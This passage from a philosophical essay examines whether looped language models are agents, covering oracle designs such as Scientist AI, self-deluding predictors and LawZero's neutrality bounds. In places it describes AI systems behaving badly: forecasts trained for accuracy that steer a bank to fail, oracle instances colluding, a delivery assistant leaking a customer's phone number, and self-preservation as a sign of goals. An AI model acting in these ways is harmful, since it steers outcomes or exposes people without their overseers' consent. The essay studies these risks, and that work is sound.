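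Recent engineering also makes the distinction between weights and history look less fundamental. *Zeva* (2026) describes a robot controller that makes several attempts at a task with its parameters fixed. After each action, the system records what the robot saw, what it did and what changed as a result, and the controller reads these records before acting again. The records therefore contain the information that the causal criterion depends on, namely the effects of the robot's actions. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares fourteen ways for a language-model agent to learn from its attempts. Some replay earlier attempts and their feedback in the prompt, some use them to update a small set of added weights, and hybrids do both with the same attempts. If a lesson counts as adaptation when software writes it into the added weights, it is hard to see why it shouldn't count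 when software writes it into the history.

One weakness of this criterion, noted in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), is that *Discovering Agents* never defines which variables count as "mechanisms", the variables that determine how the others behave. We can draw essentially the same causal model with or without them, and the procedure finds an agent in only one of the two versions. *Discovering Agents* acknowledges that its results depend on which variables the analyst includes. For example, if the diagram of the message system omits the code's choice but includes the dialling of the phone, the procedure labels the dialling as the decision.

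So the criterion can tell us whether a looped model is an agent only once we specify the change, the time allowed for adapting, and the information available. If we want to know about behaviour during a run, adaptation through the history should count. How much it counts depends on the range of changes the system can handle, since a script written to handle dead phones but not full mailboxes would also have sent the reminder.

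### Beliefs and desires kept as text

The message system has code that does the selecting, but most looped models don't, and their goal is a sentence in the prompt. If we change that sentence from "get an answer" to "make sure nobody answers", the behaviour reverses only if the model's choices follow the new sentence.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *AI Wellbeing* that such sentences can amount to beliefs and desires in a "language agent", a language model wrapped in software that lets it observe, remember and plan. They ultimately want to know whether these systems have wellbeing, but their argument about belief and desire is a separate step.

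The main example for this view is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023 with GPT-3.5 as the model. Every resident has a written backstory and a "memory stream", a growing list of observations in plain English. The software uses the model to rate each memory's importance, draw general conclusions from the memories, and write a plan for the day, which it can revise as things happen. One resident, whose backstory included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, met everyone in town, invited them, asked what activities they would like, and worked the answers into the plans.

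According to narrow dispositionalism, a common theory of mind, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true. Because each is defined in terms of the other, an agent's beliefs and desires must together fit its whole pattern of behaviour. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose that a language agent believes a proposition when its memory stream contains a sentence stating it, and desires something when the stream contains a sentence beginning "You desire that", provided the sentence comes with the right dispositions. They argue that the sentences in the party planner's memory stream meet this condition.

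Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reach the same result from interpretationism, on which a system has whatever beliefs and desires make sense of its behaviour. For example, the goal of a party makes sense of the resident's many conversations that day, which would otherwise have little connection. Interpretationists such as Dennett add that attributing beliefs to a system must explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. This condition is meant to rule out beliefs in thermometers. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel instead includes dispositions to have conscious experiences in his account of belief, so a language agent without consciousness would be at most a borderline believer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that very few theories of belief require consciousness.

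For Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, the sentence about the party has the role of a desire because of how the software uses it. The software includes it in the model's input whenever the model plans, and also uses the resident's goals to decide which new observations deserve attention. They do not claim that the sentence would be a desire on its own. An obvious objection is that the stored goals are only text, like a shopping list, and that a programmer typed the sentence. But neurons in a dish have no desires either, so being made of text doesn't prevent a goal from functioning as a desire within a larger system.

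A stronger version of the objection is that the text may not match the system's dispositions. Suppose we edit the file to read "You desire that the party fails", and the resident keeps inviting people because the model tends to write helpful characters. The file's description of the system's desire would then be false. A model could also act on a goal that no sentence in its history mentions. Dispositionalists should accept this, since they hold that dispositions determine what a system desires. But then we can't read a looped model's goals off its files, the way we could read the message system's goal off its code. We have to edit the file and see whether the behaviour changes to match.

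The party is fairly weak evidence. In most stories, a character planning a party invites people, so a model that was only continuing the story would produce many of the same conversations. The evidence would be stronger if the venue closed that morning and the resident found another, or if the resident stopped inviting people on learning that everyone was already coming.

If a language agent passed such tests, the desire would belong to the combination of the model and its backstory. The same model would plan a funeral if given a different backstory, and a model that ignored its backstory wouldn't plan anything. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare the model to a cerebral cortex, which does most of the cognitive processing in a larger system, and note that a language model alone can't form memories or execute long-term plans.

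### Acting on an oracle's answers

An oracle is a system that only answers questions and chooses its answers for their truth. In February 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed building one, Scientist AI, as a safer alternative to agents. Readers of a forum post about the paper disagreed about whether it would stay a non-agent once people used it. One commenter claimed that it becomes an agent as soon as someone acts on its advice, even by running an experiment it suggests. Another replied that whether a model is an agent surely depends on its training and can't depend on how people use it. A third took the whole-system view, suggesting that "the model + the way it is used" might be an agent even when neither is one separately.

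The commenter who had brought up training then gave a good argument against the claim about advice. An agent selects its outputs for their effects, so it has to change them if people are going to respond differently. An oracle's answers depend only on what is true, so a change in how people respond affects the results but not the answers.

In the message example, suppose two people read the predictor's figures and the phone line works. One wants an answer and makes the phone call, which has the highest figure, while the other wants no answer and waits, which has the lowest. A truthful predictor gives them the same figures, and they get opposite results. A system that aimed to get the message answered would have to mislead the second person, for instance by reporting 0.1 for a phone call. The truthful predictor by itself therefore fails the causal criterion, because its outputs don't change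 when their effects do.

The commenter set aside self-fulfilling forecasts, which are an exception. Suppose the user asks only whether the message will get an answer today, phones if the forecast is at least 0.5, and otherwise waits. If the chance of an answer is 0.7 when the user phones and 0.2 when the user waits, then either number would be a correct forecast. A rule of giving the correct answer can't decide between them, so some accident of training will, and that will affect whether the user phones. Asking about each action separately, as the message system does, avoids this particular ambiguity. Bengio and colleagues suggest having the oracle predict what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no influence. A critic in the same discussion thought this would fail if instances of the system colluded.

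Plans are a harder case. One commenter imagined asking an oracle what code to put into a robot, and then installing that code. "Which code will make the robot fetch the box?" has a true answer, but the question contains a goal, and finding the answer means searching for code that achieves it. Installing the code pushes the world towards that goal, even though the oracle gets no feedback. If the robot then meets a locked door that the code doesn't allow for, nothing revises the plan. But if the code contains a feedback loop of its own, the oracle has designed an agent.

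An oracle can therefore influence the world if someone simply acts on its answers. The combined system can adapt to what happens only if someone also brings the results back and asks again, as the user does in the case Bengio and colleagues warn about. The commenter who defended oracles agreed that a scaffolded feedback loop could in principle easily produce dangerous agency, but was much less worried about an oracle that outputs a plan.

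Another participant thought it easy to turn an oracle into an agent by accident, because it becomes one as soon as its outputs reach the world by any consistent route, "even absent feedback loops". The last part seems too strong if agency requires responding to consequences during a run. But people can easily supply the feedback without meaning to. A user does this by returning the next morning to describe what went wrong. A driver does it by following every instruction from Google Maps, because the phone keeps reporting the car's position and the program finds a new route after a missed turn. Together, the driver and the program reach the destination despite road closures, and they would go somewhere else if given a different address. MacDermott and colleagues count satellite navigation systems as somewhat goal-directed, though with no drive towards self-preservation. The driver still has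 other goals and can ignore an instruction, whereas a plain `carry_out` line executes every instruction it receives.

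## The view that training on consequences makes the agent

On this view, running a language model in a loop gives only an imitation of agency, and often a bad one, unless the model has been trained on the consequences of its outputs. A model trained only to predict produces outputs that reflect what was likely in the records it learned from. Reinforcement learning instead makes outputs more likely if they led to good results and less likely if they led to bad ones. Part of the case for this view is about competence. A looped predictor can switch to a reminder when the phone line is dead, but it may still be a poor agent, because even a perfect predictor can act badly once software carries out its predictions. The rest of the case is about goals, because training that rewards results may give a model a preference for some results over others.

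### Mistaking a guess for expertise

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an expert trader who can tell whether a share is about to rise or fall. The two are equally likely. The expert buys before every rise, sells before every fall, and always makes a profit. A model then learns to predict the expert's records, which leave out the information the expert used to foresee each price change. Half the records read "bought, made a profit" and half read "sold, made a profit".

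The model's best prediction of the next trade is therefore 50% buy and 50% sell. Given the trade, it predicts a certain profit. Both predictions are correct as long as the expert is trading. If a scaffold instead samples "buy" from the model and carries it out, the chance of a profit is only 50%, because the trade was chosen at random. But the history looks just like one of the expert's, so the model still predicts a certain profit.

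Write $\theta$ for the direction in which the share is about to move. For the expert, buying implies that $\theta$ is "up", so

$$P(\text{profit} \mid \text{buy}) = \sum_\theta P(\text{profit} \mid \theta, \text{buy})\,P(\theta \mid \text{buy}) = 1.$$

When the purchase has nothing to do with $\theta$, it gives no information about $\theta$, and the right calculation is

$$P(\text{profit} \mid do(\text{buy})) = \sum_\theta P(\text{profit} \mid \theta, \text{buy})\,P(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

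The $do$ marks an action that someone has imposed from outside, as opposed to one that the expert chose for a reason.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, had already described the general problem, which they call self-delusion. A model that learned from people who had information it couldn't see treats its own actions as evidence about that information. Their slot-machine example shows that feedback, such as the trader's losses, may not correct this.

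The machine has five arms. The best one pays out with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. An expert who knows which arm is best pulls it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. A model of this expert then has to play without knowing the best arm. After each pull, the model updates its odds that the arm it pulled is the best one rather than a particular other arm. A payout should multiply these odds by 0.75/0.25 = 3, and a failure to pay should divide them by 3. But if the model treats the pull as the expert's, it also multiplies them by 0.6/0.1 = 6.

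| How the model reads its own pull | Odds after a payout | Odds after no payout |
|---|---|---|
| As the expert's choice | × 18 | × 2 |
| As no evidence about the best arm | × 3 | × ⅓ |

The first row is absurd, because every failure makes the model more confident that it has found the best arm. Ortega and colleagues report three runs of twenty pulls for each way of interpreting the model's pulls. When the model treated its own pulls as the expert's, it settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs. In one of these, it pulled the same bad arm 19 times and collected five payouts. When it learned only from the payouts, it eventually pulled the best arm almost every time in all three runs. Three runs are not much evidence, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on them.

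This system has everything the six-line loop provides, including a full history. It fails because of how the model processes that history, so the deflationary view is right that a good loop cannot guarantee good adaptation.

The same thing can happen inside a single output. In an example from Douglas and colleagues, a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper guesses "Maxwell". From the next token on, its input contains a statement that Maxwell wrote the paper, and in human-written text such a statement usually comes from someone who knows. The model may then commit more strongly to its guess.

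Ortega and colleagues expect this effect to be negligible if the observations reveal most of what the expert knew. A coding agent that has printed the relevant files may have nearly as much information as the programmers it imitates. But if those programmers chose a design because of a conversation with a customer, the files may not record that reason. More records of the same kind wouldn't help, even if they included every possible sequence of actions and results, because they would still omit the reason for each action.

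### Expecting to play badly

A predictor can also be wrong about its own future. Douglas and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Playing three diamonds always wins, so it is the best strategy. A player who opens with a heart wins with probability 1/2, whatever the other two choices are. A player who opens with a diamond and later plays a heart always loses.

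Suppose a model learns from players who choose every card at random. Half of them open with a heart, and half of those win, which adds 1/4 to the probability of winning. One in eight plays three diamonds, which adds another 1/8. Random play therefore wins with probability 3/8.

A scaffold now tells the model that the player wins, and asks for the cards one at a time. Of the total winning probability of 3/8, only 1/8 comes from games that open with a diamond, so the model opens with a diamond with probability 1/3. It always follows a diamond with two more, since no other continuation wins. The looped predictor therefore wins with probability

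$$\tfrac{1}{3}\times 1 + \tfrac{2}{3}\times\tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

This is much better than 3/8, but the model still usually opens with a heart, even though it is certain to win if it opens with a diamond. It does this because most of the players it learned from would have ruined a diamond opening on the second or third card. Douglas and colleagues call this mismatch predictor-policy incoherence.

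Retraining gradually removes the heart opening. The developer collects the games that the looped model won, trains the model on them, and repeats. A diamond opening now wins twice as often as a heart opening, so each round doubles the odds that the model opens with a diamond rather than a heart.

| Player | Opens with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Looped predictor of random play | 1/3 | 2/3 |
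| After one round of retraining | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| After two rounds | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| After three rounds | 4/5 | 9/10 |

We can also work out what the repetition adds. If the scaffold asks the model only for the first card and draws the other two at random, it wins with probability 1/3 × 1/4 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 5/12. Asking for every card raises this to 2/3, and retraining takes it towards 1. (A single call that wrote down all three cards would also win 2/3 of the time, because nothing comes back from outside between the rounds.)

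Douglas and colleagues prove that this kind of retraining approaches the best possible play in any game with finitely many states, actions and rounds that ends in a win or a loss. The proof requires the original players to have tried every action at least occasionally, because retraining cannot increase the frequency of an action that never occurs.

Code that searches ahead could also fix the problem, without retraining. It could use the original predictor to estimate the probability of a win after each of the eight possible sequences. That probability is 1 for three diamonds, so the code would choose them and win every time. If the code compared only the first cards, it would do worse than the looped predictor. The predictor gives a 1/4 chance of winning after opening with a diamond and a 1/2 chance after opening with a heart, so the code would always open with a heart and win half its games.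 A scaffold can therefore make up for the predictor's low estimates if it searches far enough ahead, which is easy with eight sequences but infeasible with $10^{13}$.

### Retraining in practice

Douglas and colleagues tested both failures in 2024 on small transformers, the type of network that language models use. One model learned to open a padlock with 15 switches by flipping one switch per turn. Ten positions of the code were the same in every game and five varied. The experts in the training records knew the whole code, so the model learned that the lock opens soon after somebody flips the last few switches. It then predicted the same after its own guesses. Further training on its own attempts, including the failures, reduced the measured gap between its predictions and the true chance of success from 1.39 to 0.18, but its success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. A model trained on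 random play instead of expert play succeeded 0.05% of the time.

In this test, almost all of the skill came from imitation, and training on results mainly corrected the model's confidence. Likewise, retraining the trader on its own trades would teach it that a purchase pays off half the time, but not when to buy.

The other test used a Decision Transformer, a predictor trained on games together with their outcomes. A user can ask it for winning moves by putting a win at the start of the record. Douglas and colleagues trained one on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, had it play for a win against a random opponent, and then retrained it twice on 10,000 of its own games. With a win counting as 1 and a draw as 0.5, its average score when it moved first rose from 0.71 to 0.82 and then 0.83. When it wasn't asked to win, its score moving first also rose, from 0.57 to 0.77. The model had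 come to play some of its winning moves without being asked, which is roughly what the training view predicts. However, the measured incoherence for the first player fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63. The theory predicts a fall only in the long run, so this result doesn't contradict it, but gives it little support.

Douglas and colleagues left full-size language models to later work. When developers train a model on its own agent runs, as MiniMax did, the training includes the results of actions as well as the actions, so both failures should be less common. Reasoning models seem less prone to compound their own earlier errors, but they differ from base models in many other ways, so training on their own runs may not be the reason.

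Training on a model's own outputs would help only if the data include what happened next. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a language model's text ends up in its later training data, relearning from it will only confirm the model's mistakes. Similarly, a trader that studies a list of its own purchases, with no record of which ones made money, cannot discover that it was guessing.

### Rewards and goals

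Both failures are cases of acting badly, and a system can have a goal and still pursue it badly. Defenders of the view that training on consequences makes the agent therefore also need to connect that training with having a goal.

The philosopher Patrick Butlin defends such a connection in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2024). He argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning satisfy plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency, and that those which also search ahead with a model of their environment can act for reasons. The README task shows why this idea is appealing. A text predictor reports that the diagram is in place because people tend to write that at such a point in a transcript. If a developer instead rewards a model only when the file contains a diagram, false reports become less likely and working edits more likely. The model's behaviour then depends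 on what tends to get the diagram into the file, which is a large part of having the diagram as a goal.

One problem is that two models can behave identically even though only one of them had this training. Suppose a developer trains a second model until it perfectly imitates the first one's transcripts. Locking the README would not distinguish them, because both would find the same way around the obstacle. If goal-directedness is a tendency in behaviour, either both models have it or neither does. Training on consequences would then be a common cause of agency, not part of what agency is.

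A defender could reply that the second model got its behaviour from one that did learn from consequences. That is true, but a base model also gets its behaviour by imitating people who spent their lives learning from consequences. The reply therefore makes it hard to draw a sharp line between predictors and agents.

*Predictive Minds* (2023), by Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, treats agency as a matter of degree. It draws on active inference, a theory from neuroscience which holds that an organism can reduce its prediction errors either by revising its predictions or by changing the world to match them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that language models fit the theory fairly well, except that they lack a tight feedback loop between acting in the world and perceiving the effects, and they expect this loop to tighten. A scaffold provides one version of the loop by returning the result of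 each command within seconds, but it doesn't change the model's weights. Training on agent runs adds a slower loop that does. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that a system with a tighter loop might start to reduce its prediction errors by changing the world.

### Forecasts that alter the outcome

Rewarding accuracy can have this effect even in a simple case. Suppose a model publishes the probability that a certain bank will fail this month, and the bank's customers read it (all figures invented). If the forecast is below 0.5, they leave their money in the bank, and it fails with probability 0.3. If the forecast is 0.5 or more, they rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails with probability 0.98. This forecast has two correct answers, 0.3 and 0.98, like the self-fulfilling forecast about the message.

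Now suppose the developer trains the model on the accuracy of its published forecasts, measured by squared error. A forecast of 0.3 has an expected error of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A forecast of 0.98 has an expected error of 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.02. Although the developer asked only for accuracy, training will favour the forecast that ruins the bank, because a bank that is almost certain to fail is easier to predict than one that might survive. Training on a fixed set of old records would not create this incentive, since the model's forecasts could not affect the outcomes.

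There may also be no correct forecast. If drivers avoid a road whenever the forecast probability of a jam is at least 0.5, a jam might have probability 0.2 after a forecast that high and 0.8 after a lower one, so any forecast the model publishes would be wrong.

In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose to train a predictor only on hypothetical questions about its own answers. For example, it would be asked "What would be the probability of failure if you answered 0.3?", and then the same question for other numbers. The predictor can answer each question correctly without preferring one outcome over another, and something outside it decides which number to publish. They admit that making the hypothetical answers accurate is still an open problem.

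The decision about what to publish still affects the world. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a rule that does not depend on those effects, such as picking the forecast that is least committal about the future, which for the bank is 0.3. Bengio and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on a disinterested predictor, also allow the scaffold to pick the forecast with the lower predicted harm. This also gives 0.3, but here the code is explicitly written to favor one outcome. If no forecast is correct, their scaffold searches for the one with the smallest error. For the road this is 0.5, which is still off by 0.3.

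### Building a predictor without that training

If training on consequences produces agency, a developer who doesn't want an agent can avoid that training. Douglas and colleagues suggest deliberately preserving the failures of looped predictors, so that a powerful model stays mistaken about what it can bring about. This safeguard seems fragile, since by their own account anyone who retrains the model on its own runs will remove those failures. The nonprofit LawZero is attempting something more ambitious with Scientist AI, a predictor meant to be very accurate about the world, including its own effects on it, and to have no preference about what happens.

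The design tries to build up only intelligence, one of the three pillars of agency, and not the other two, affordances and goal-directedness. Fornasiere and colleagues describe a goal-directed system as one that favours some outcome over another when all else is equal. A classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities doesn't do this, but it does if its developer artificially doubles the weight of one class.

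Ordinary training data are a problem for this plan because a model that imitates people may also imitate their purposes. Bengio and colleagues would therefore convert most of the data into records of who said what. A sentence claiming that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards becomes a record that a Flat Earth Society web page stated this in 2025, which is true even though the claim is false. The predictor has to explain why someone wrote the sentence, which includes estimating whether the claim is true.

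The rule against rewarding the predictor for what its outputs cause also covers the choice of which saved version to keep. A company that kept whichever version its customers had liked best would break the rule, even if no reward appeared in its code. The rule still allows the predictor to learn what effects its outputs have, and it allows data from a past deployment to be used in a later training run as ordinary records.

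Bengio and colleagues use symmetry to make neutrality precise. If two futures are equally likely on the evidence, swapping them should also swap a neutral predictor's answers. In one of their examples, a number moves up or down by 1 at each step. The predictor publishes the probability of an upward step, and any published value between 1/4 and 3/4 becomes the true probability. A predictor could therefore steer the number to 5 by publishing 3/4 whenever the number is below 5 and 1/4 whenever it is above.

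By symmetry, a neutral predictor must give an upward step from −3 the same probability as a downward step from 3. The test rules out the predictor that steers towards 5, which gives 3/4 to the first and 1/4 to the second. But a predictor that steers towards 0 passes, because 0 is its own mirror image and both steps get 3/4. Bengio and colleagues point out this gap. The test excludes preferences between futures that it can swap, so its protection depends on how many such pairs the world contains.

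A half-trained predictor makes lopsided errors anyway, so the paper imposes neutrality on the training process and not on every predictor along the way. It then bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous one:

$$P(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R.$$

If randomly initialised predictors are grouped by their distance from the training target, $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000 (invented figures), the bound would be one in a million.

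The proof takes a few lines of algebra, so the argument depends almost entirely on whether $R$ is small and $C$ is modest. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In their example, the predictor screens a chatbot's replies to 100 users who start out healthy, and the harm occurs only if it misses 100 dangerous replies to each user. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is $0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}$.

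According to the paper, this is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Even so, the figure is misleadingly small. A single blind spot, such as a failure to recognise slow manipulation, could cause all 10,000 errors at once, and the share would then be much closer to 1%. The paper sets aside honest, uncoordinated mistakes, but mistakes from a shared blind spot would look coordinated even without a hidden goal.

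The argument that $C$ is modest relies on the central idea of this view. Without a reward for consequences, training does not select for the rare predictors that would cause a particular harm, so it could favour them only by accident. This is plausible but hard to check. Bengio and colleagues say that neither quantity can be computed directly in practice, and that experiments could refute a claim that $R$ is small but could not establish it. They also have to assume that an ideal predictor behind the same guardrail would be safe over a whole deployment, because many answers that each add an acceptable risk could together add an unacceptable one.

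Even if all of this works, the predictor can still become part of an agent. A scaffold could have an untrusted model propose actions and use the predictor to block the harmful ones. Bengio and colleagues state that this system may be agentic even though the predictor is not. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) excludes such systems from the safety case, along with deliberate misuse and one-off honest mistakes.

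Fornasiere and colleagues go further and list deployment scaffolding, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, as a way to make a text predictor goal-directed. The organisation that has done most to design AI without training on consequences therefore does not claim that such training is the only source of agency. It comes closer to claiming that this training can put goals inside a model, where they are hard to see, while a scaffold puts them in code that somebody can read.

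### Learning from feedback without retraining

A looped model can also learn from consequences through its history alone, as happened in the slot-machine runs where the model found the best arm. If what matters is the ability to learn from results during a run, it is not obvious why the weights have to change.

Defenders of the training view can reply that the model needs earlier training to use its history well. Ortega and colleagues describe such training, which they call counterfactual teaching. The model is given a new slot machine and predicts which arm an expert would pull. The scaffold samples an arm from that prediction, pulls it, and adds the result to the history. Meanwhile, an expert who knows the best arm shows which one they would have pulled, and the developer adjusts the weights to make that choice more likely. After many machines, the developer freezes the weights, and the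 model can find the best arm of a new machine without the expert.

This shows that training matters, because the expert's old records alone would have left the model deluded. But the procedure scores the model only on how well it predicts the expert in situations that the model's own actions have led to, and never rewards a payout. A model can therefore become good at learning from results without being rewarded for good results, but it needs practice on histories that contain its own uninformed choices.

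Ordinary code can sometimes supply the same thing. The scaffold keeps a probability for each arm being the best and updates these probabilities from the payouts alone. Before each pull, it draws one arm at random according to them and uses the predictor to work out what the expert would do if that arm were the best. Ortega and colleagues show that this is equivalent to treating past actions correctly. The predictor doesn't need retraining, but somebody has to list in advance everything the expert might have known. The list has five entries for the slot machine, but nobody could write one for the author of a large code base.

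A language model might manage part of this without special training, since human text often says whether someone knew the answer or was guessing. One could test this by describing the same pull to a base model in two ways. Suppose that arm 3 paid nothing. The odds that it is the best arm should double if an expert chose it, and fall to a third of their earlier value if a die chose it. One could then run the model in a loop and see how it interprets its own pulls. If it treats them like rolls of the die, a model never trained on consequences can adapt competently in a loop. If it treats them like the expert's choices, the model lacks something that the loop does not provide.

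## The view that no loop is enough for agency

Some philosophers would say that a looped model is not an agent even if it finds another way to deliver its diagram when the README is locked, and even if training on consequences has made it good at doing so. They accept that the system selects actions, but they think a full agent must also have its own goals, be a single subject that lasts through time, or be able to act for reasons and answer for the result. On these accounts, a loop may supply part of what is missing, but it is never enough.

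### Goals that come from staying in existence

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) belongs to the enactive tradition, which explains minds by starting from how living things keep themselves going. On its account, an agent must produce or at least sustain itself, which gives it a boundary that no observer drew (individuality). The agent's survival must depend on certain conditions, which makes some things good for it and others bad (normativity). It must also regulate its interactions with its surroundings according to those norms, so that it is the source of its behaviour (interactional asymmetry).

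A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism makes the membrane that separates it from the water. Sugar is good for it because its metabolism needs sugar, and a poison that breaks down the membrane is bad for it. The bacterium also moves itself to where there is more sugar. A hospital patient in a nurse's care gets what is good for them too, but isn't acting, because the behaviour comes from the nurse.

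This account is attractive because it explains why failure matters to an agent. Nothing goes wrong for a thermostat when the heater breaks, and if Codex leaves the README without a diagram, only the user has lost anything. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) also deny that current AI systems have genuine agency, partly because the systems work within pre-programmed objectives. That objection concerns only where goals come from. Barandiaran and Almendros's objection is better because it would apply even to a looped model that had invented its own task.

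They conclude that ChatGPT lacks individuality, because it depends on people to maintain it, and normativity, because its developers chose the measure of error that its training reduces. They partly grant it interactional asymmetry. A model that only answers prompts is reactive, but feeding its outputs back to it, especially in a scaffold with memory and tools, brings it closer to being the source of what happens. They compare a bare model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and regains his agency through notes and photographs. The notes can do this for him because he is a living person with purposes, which a looped model is not.

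A developer could try to give a looped model the stakes it lacks by making it pay for its own server out of what it earns, so that the scaffold stops for good when the account is empty. The model might then turn down unpaid work when the balance is low. An enactivist could reply that the system still doesn't make its own parts, and that the developer could delete the rule about the account, whereas nobody can exempt a bacterium from needing food. But a second system, with plentiful funds and an instruction to act as if it had none, could turn down exactly the same work. If only a system that makes its own parts can be an agent, the requirement no longer concerns how the system behaves.

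MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a drive to stay in existence may follow from having goals, rather than the reverse, because an agent that doesn't persist cannot coherently pursue a goal. If so, self-preservation in a looped model would be evidence that it already had a goal. A lack of self-preservation would be only weak evidence that it had none, since a system has almost no reason to protect itself during a ten-minute task.

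### One subject, or many readers of the same notes

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, for whom an intention is a commitment that limits which options are worth considering later. For example, a person who has decided to catch the six o'clock train does not reconsider every minute, and turns down a drink that would make them late. Such an intention seems to need someone who holds it from the decision until the train leaves. A looped model looks more like a night shift on which a new worker arrives every minute, reads the logbook, does one thing, writes it down and leaves. The work may get done even though no worker held an intention throughout the night.

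*The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) defends this requirement, arguing that language models can "stage continuity" by carrying text forward or retrieving notes, without any lasting state that constrains what they generate. Anyone who thinks such a system persists has to explain how a correction made today constrains what it does next week, and not only its next reply. The philosopher Jonathan Birch calls the impression of one lasting conversational partner an illusion, though the blog post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* disputes this.

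Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, turn the worry into something one could measure. In *Position* (2025) they had already argued that people should not treat looped models as normal agents, because these systems inherit the unpredictability of the model inside. The newer paper describes a scaffold at any step by its state

$$s = (C, N, f, D),$$

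where $C$ is the text in the model's context, $N$ is the stored notes, $f$ is a set of on/off flags such as one that disables a tool, and $D$ is the documents that the scaffold has retrieved for current use. Model calls, retrievals, memory writes and tool calls move the scaffold from one state to the next.

An identity, in this paper, is a list of ingredients $g_1, \dots, g_k$, such as a name, a role, a goal and a rule. Each ingredient corresponds to a condition that a tester can check, for example that a certain sentence is in the context. An ingredient is active at a step if it is present in a way that can affect the next model call. (One clause of the formal definition would count a rule as active merely because it is in storage. The paper's own example rejects this, sensibly, since the model cannot read a note that the scaffold hasn't retrieved.)

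Now take a window of several steps and write $s_j \models g_i$ when ingredient $i$ is active at step $j$. There are two ways for the identity to be present:

$$\text{occurrence: } \forall i\,\exists j\;(s_j \models g_i) \qquad\qquad \text{co-instantiation: } \exists j\,\forall i\;(s_j \models g_i).$$

Occurrence means that every ingredient is active at some step or other. Co-instantiation means that at some single step they are all active together.

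Suppose a company's delivery assistant starts a fresh history for every message, and its scaffold copies in only the stored notes that resemble the message. One note says to get Mrs Ito's parcel to her by Friday, and another says never to hand out a customer's phone number.

| Message | Task active | Rule active | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manager asks about the rule on phone numbers | no | yes | states the rule correctly |
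| The courier says Mrs Ito isn't answering the door | yes | no | sends her phone number |
| The manager asks about the rule again | no | yes | states the rule correctly |

Any two consecutive messages contain both ingredients between them, but no single message contains both. Perrier and Bennett define a weak persistence score, the share of windows in which each ingredient appears at some point, and a strong one, the share in which all the ingredients appear together. With windows of two messages, the assistant scores 1 for weak persistence and 0 for strong persistence. A manager who tests the assistant by asking about its rules will find nothing wrong.

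Better retrieval would help only if it brought the rule into the context when the courier wrote. Perrier and Bennett show that retrieval can even lower the strong score, because long passages may push some of the instructions out of the context. The scaffold still has to include the right rule in the right call, and space alone rarely prevents this, since a context of 200,000 tokens can hold 4,000 rules of 50 tokens each.

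The strong score can miss the same failure. If both notes had been in the history at the first message, a window covering the first two messages would pass, even though the rule was missing when the courier wrote. A tester should therefore check the ingredients at the call that picks the action. Even this check has limits, because a model may ignore a rule it has just read, and a model trained never to give out phone numbers may follow the rule without any note. Unlike night-shift workers who share only a logbook, the calls also share the same weights.

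The paper reports no measurements of real scaffolds, and its theorems don't show that every loop fails. In the six-line loop, the instructions and the task are in the history at every call, so everything written there is active together until something shortens the history. Perrier and Bennett suggest keeping the rule permanently in the input, or using code to block an action unless the required rules are active. Besides, a person who forgets a rule at the wrong moment is still the same person. The test usefully measures how coherent a system is, but it doesn't settle whether there is a subject.

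If there is an agent, it is unclear what it would be. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) considers the model itself, the hardware running it, and the "virtual instance", the model as it takes part in one conversation, on whatever hardware. Philosophers have tended to favour the virtual instance, though the paper adds two candidates based on the persona the model adopts. *Against Coercion* (2026) also favours the virtual instance, on the grounds that attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, carries beliefs and intentions forward through a session. This weakens the comparison with a night shift, because a worker who could rebuild the previous worker's state of mind from the logbook would be close to a continuation of that worker. But the scaffold has to keep the relevant text. If it deletes the model's earlier reasoning before each call, as in the MiniMax experiment, an intention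 that appeared only in that reasoning may be lost.

*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) locates identity in durable stored state instead. On this account, if a company replaces the model behind a personal assistant but keeps the assistant's memory and unfinished tasks, the user still has the same agent, even though the virtual instance has ended. Both descriptions could be right, because the paper uses "identity" in a functional sense and makes no metaphysical claim. An experiment could separately test whether the new model keeps a promise that the old one made.

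### Acting for reasons and answering for the result

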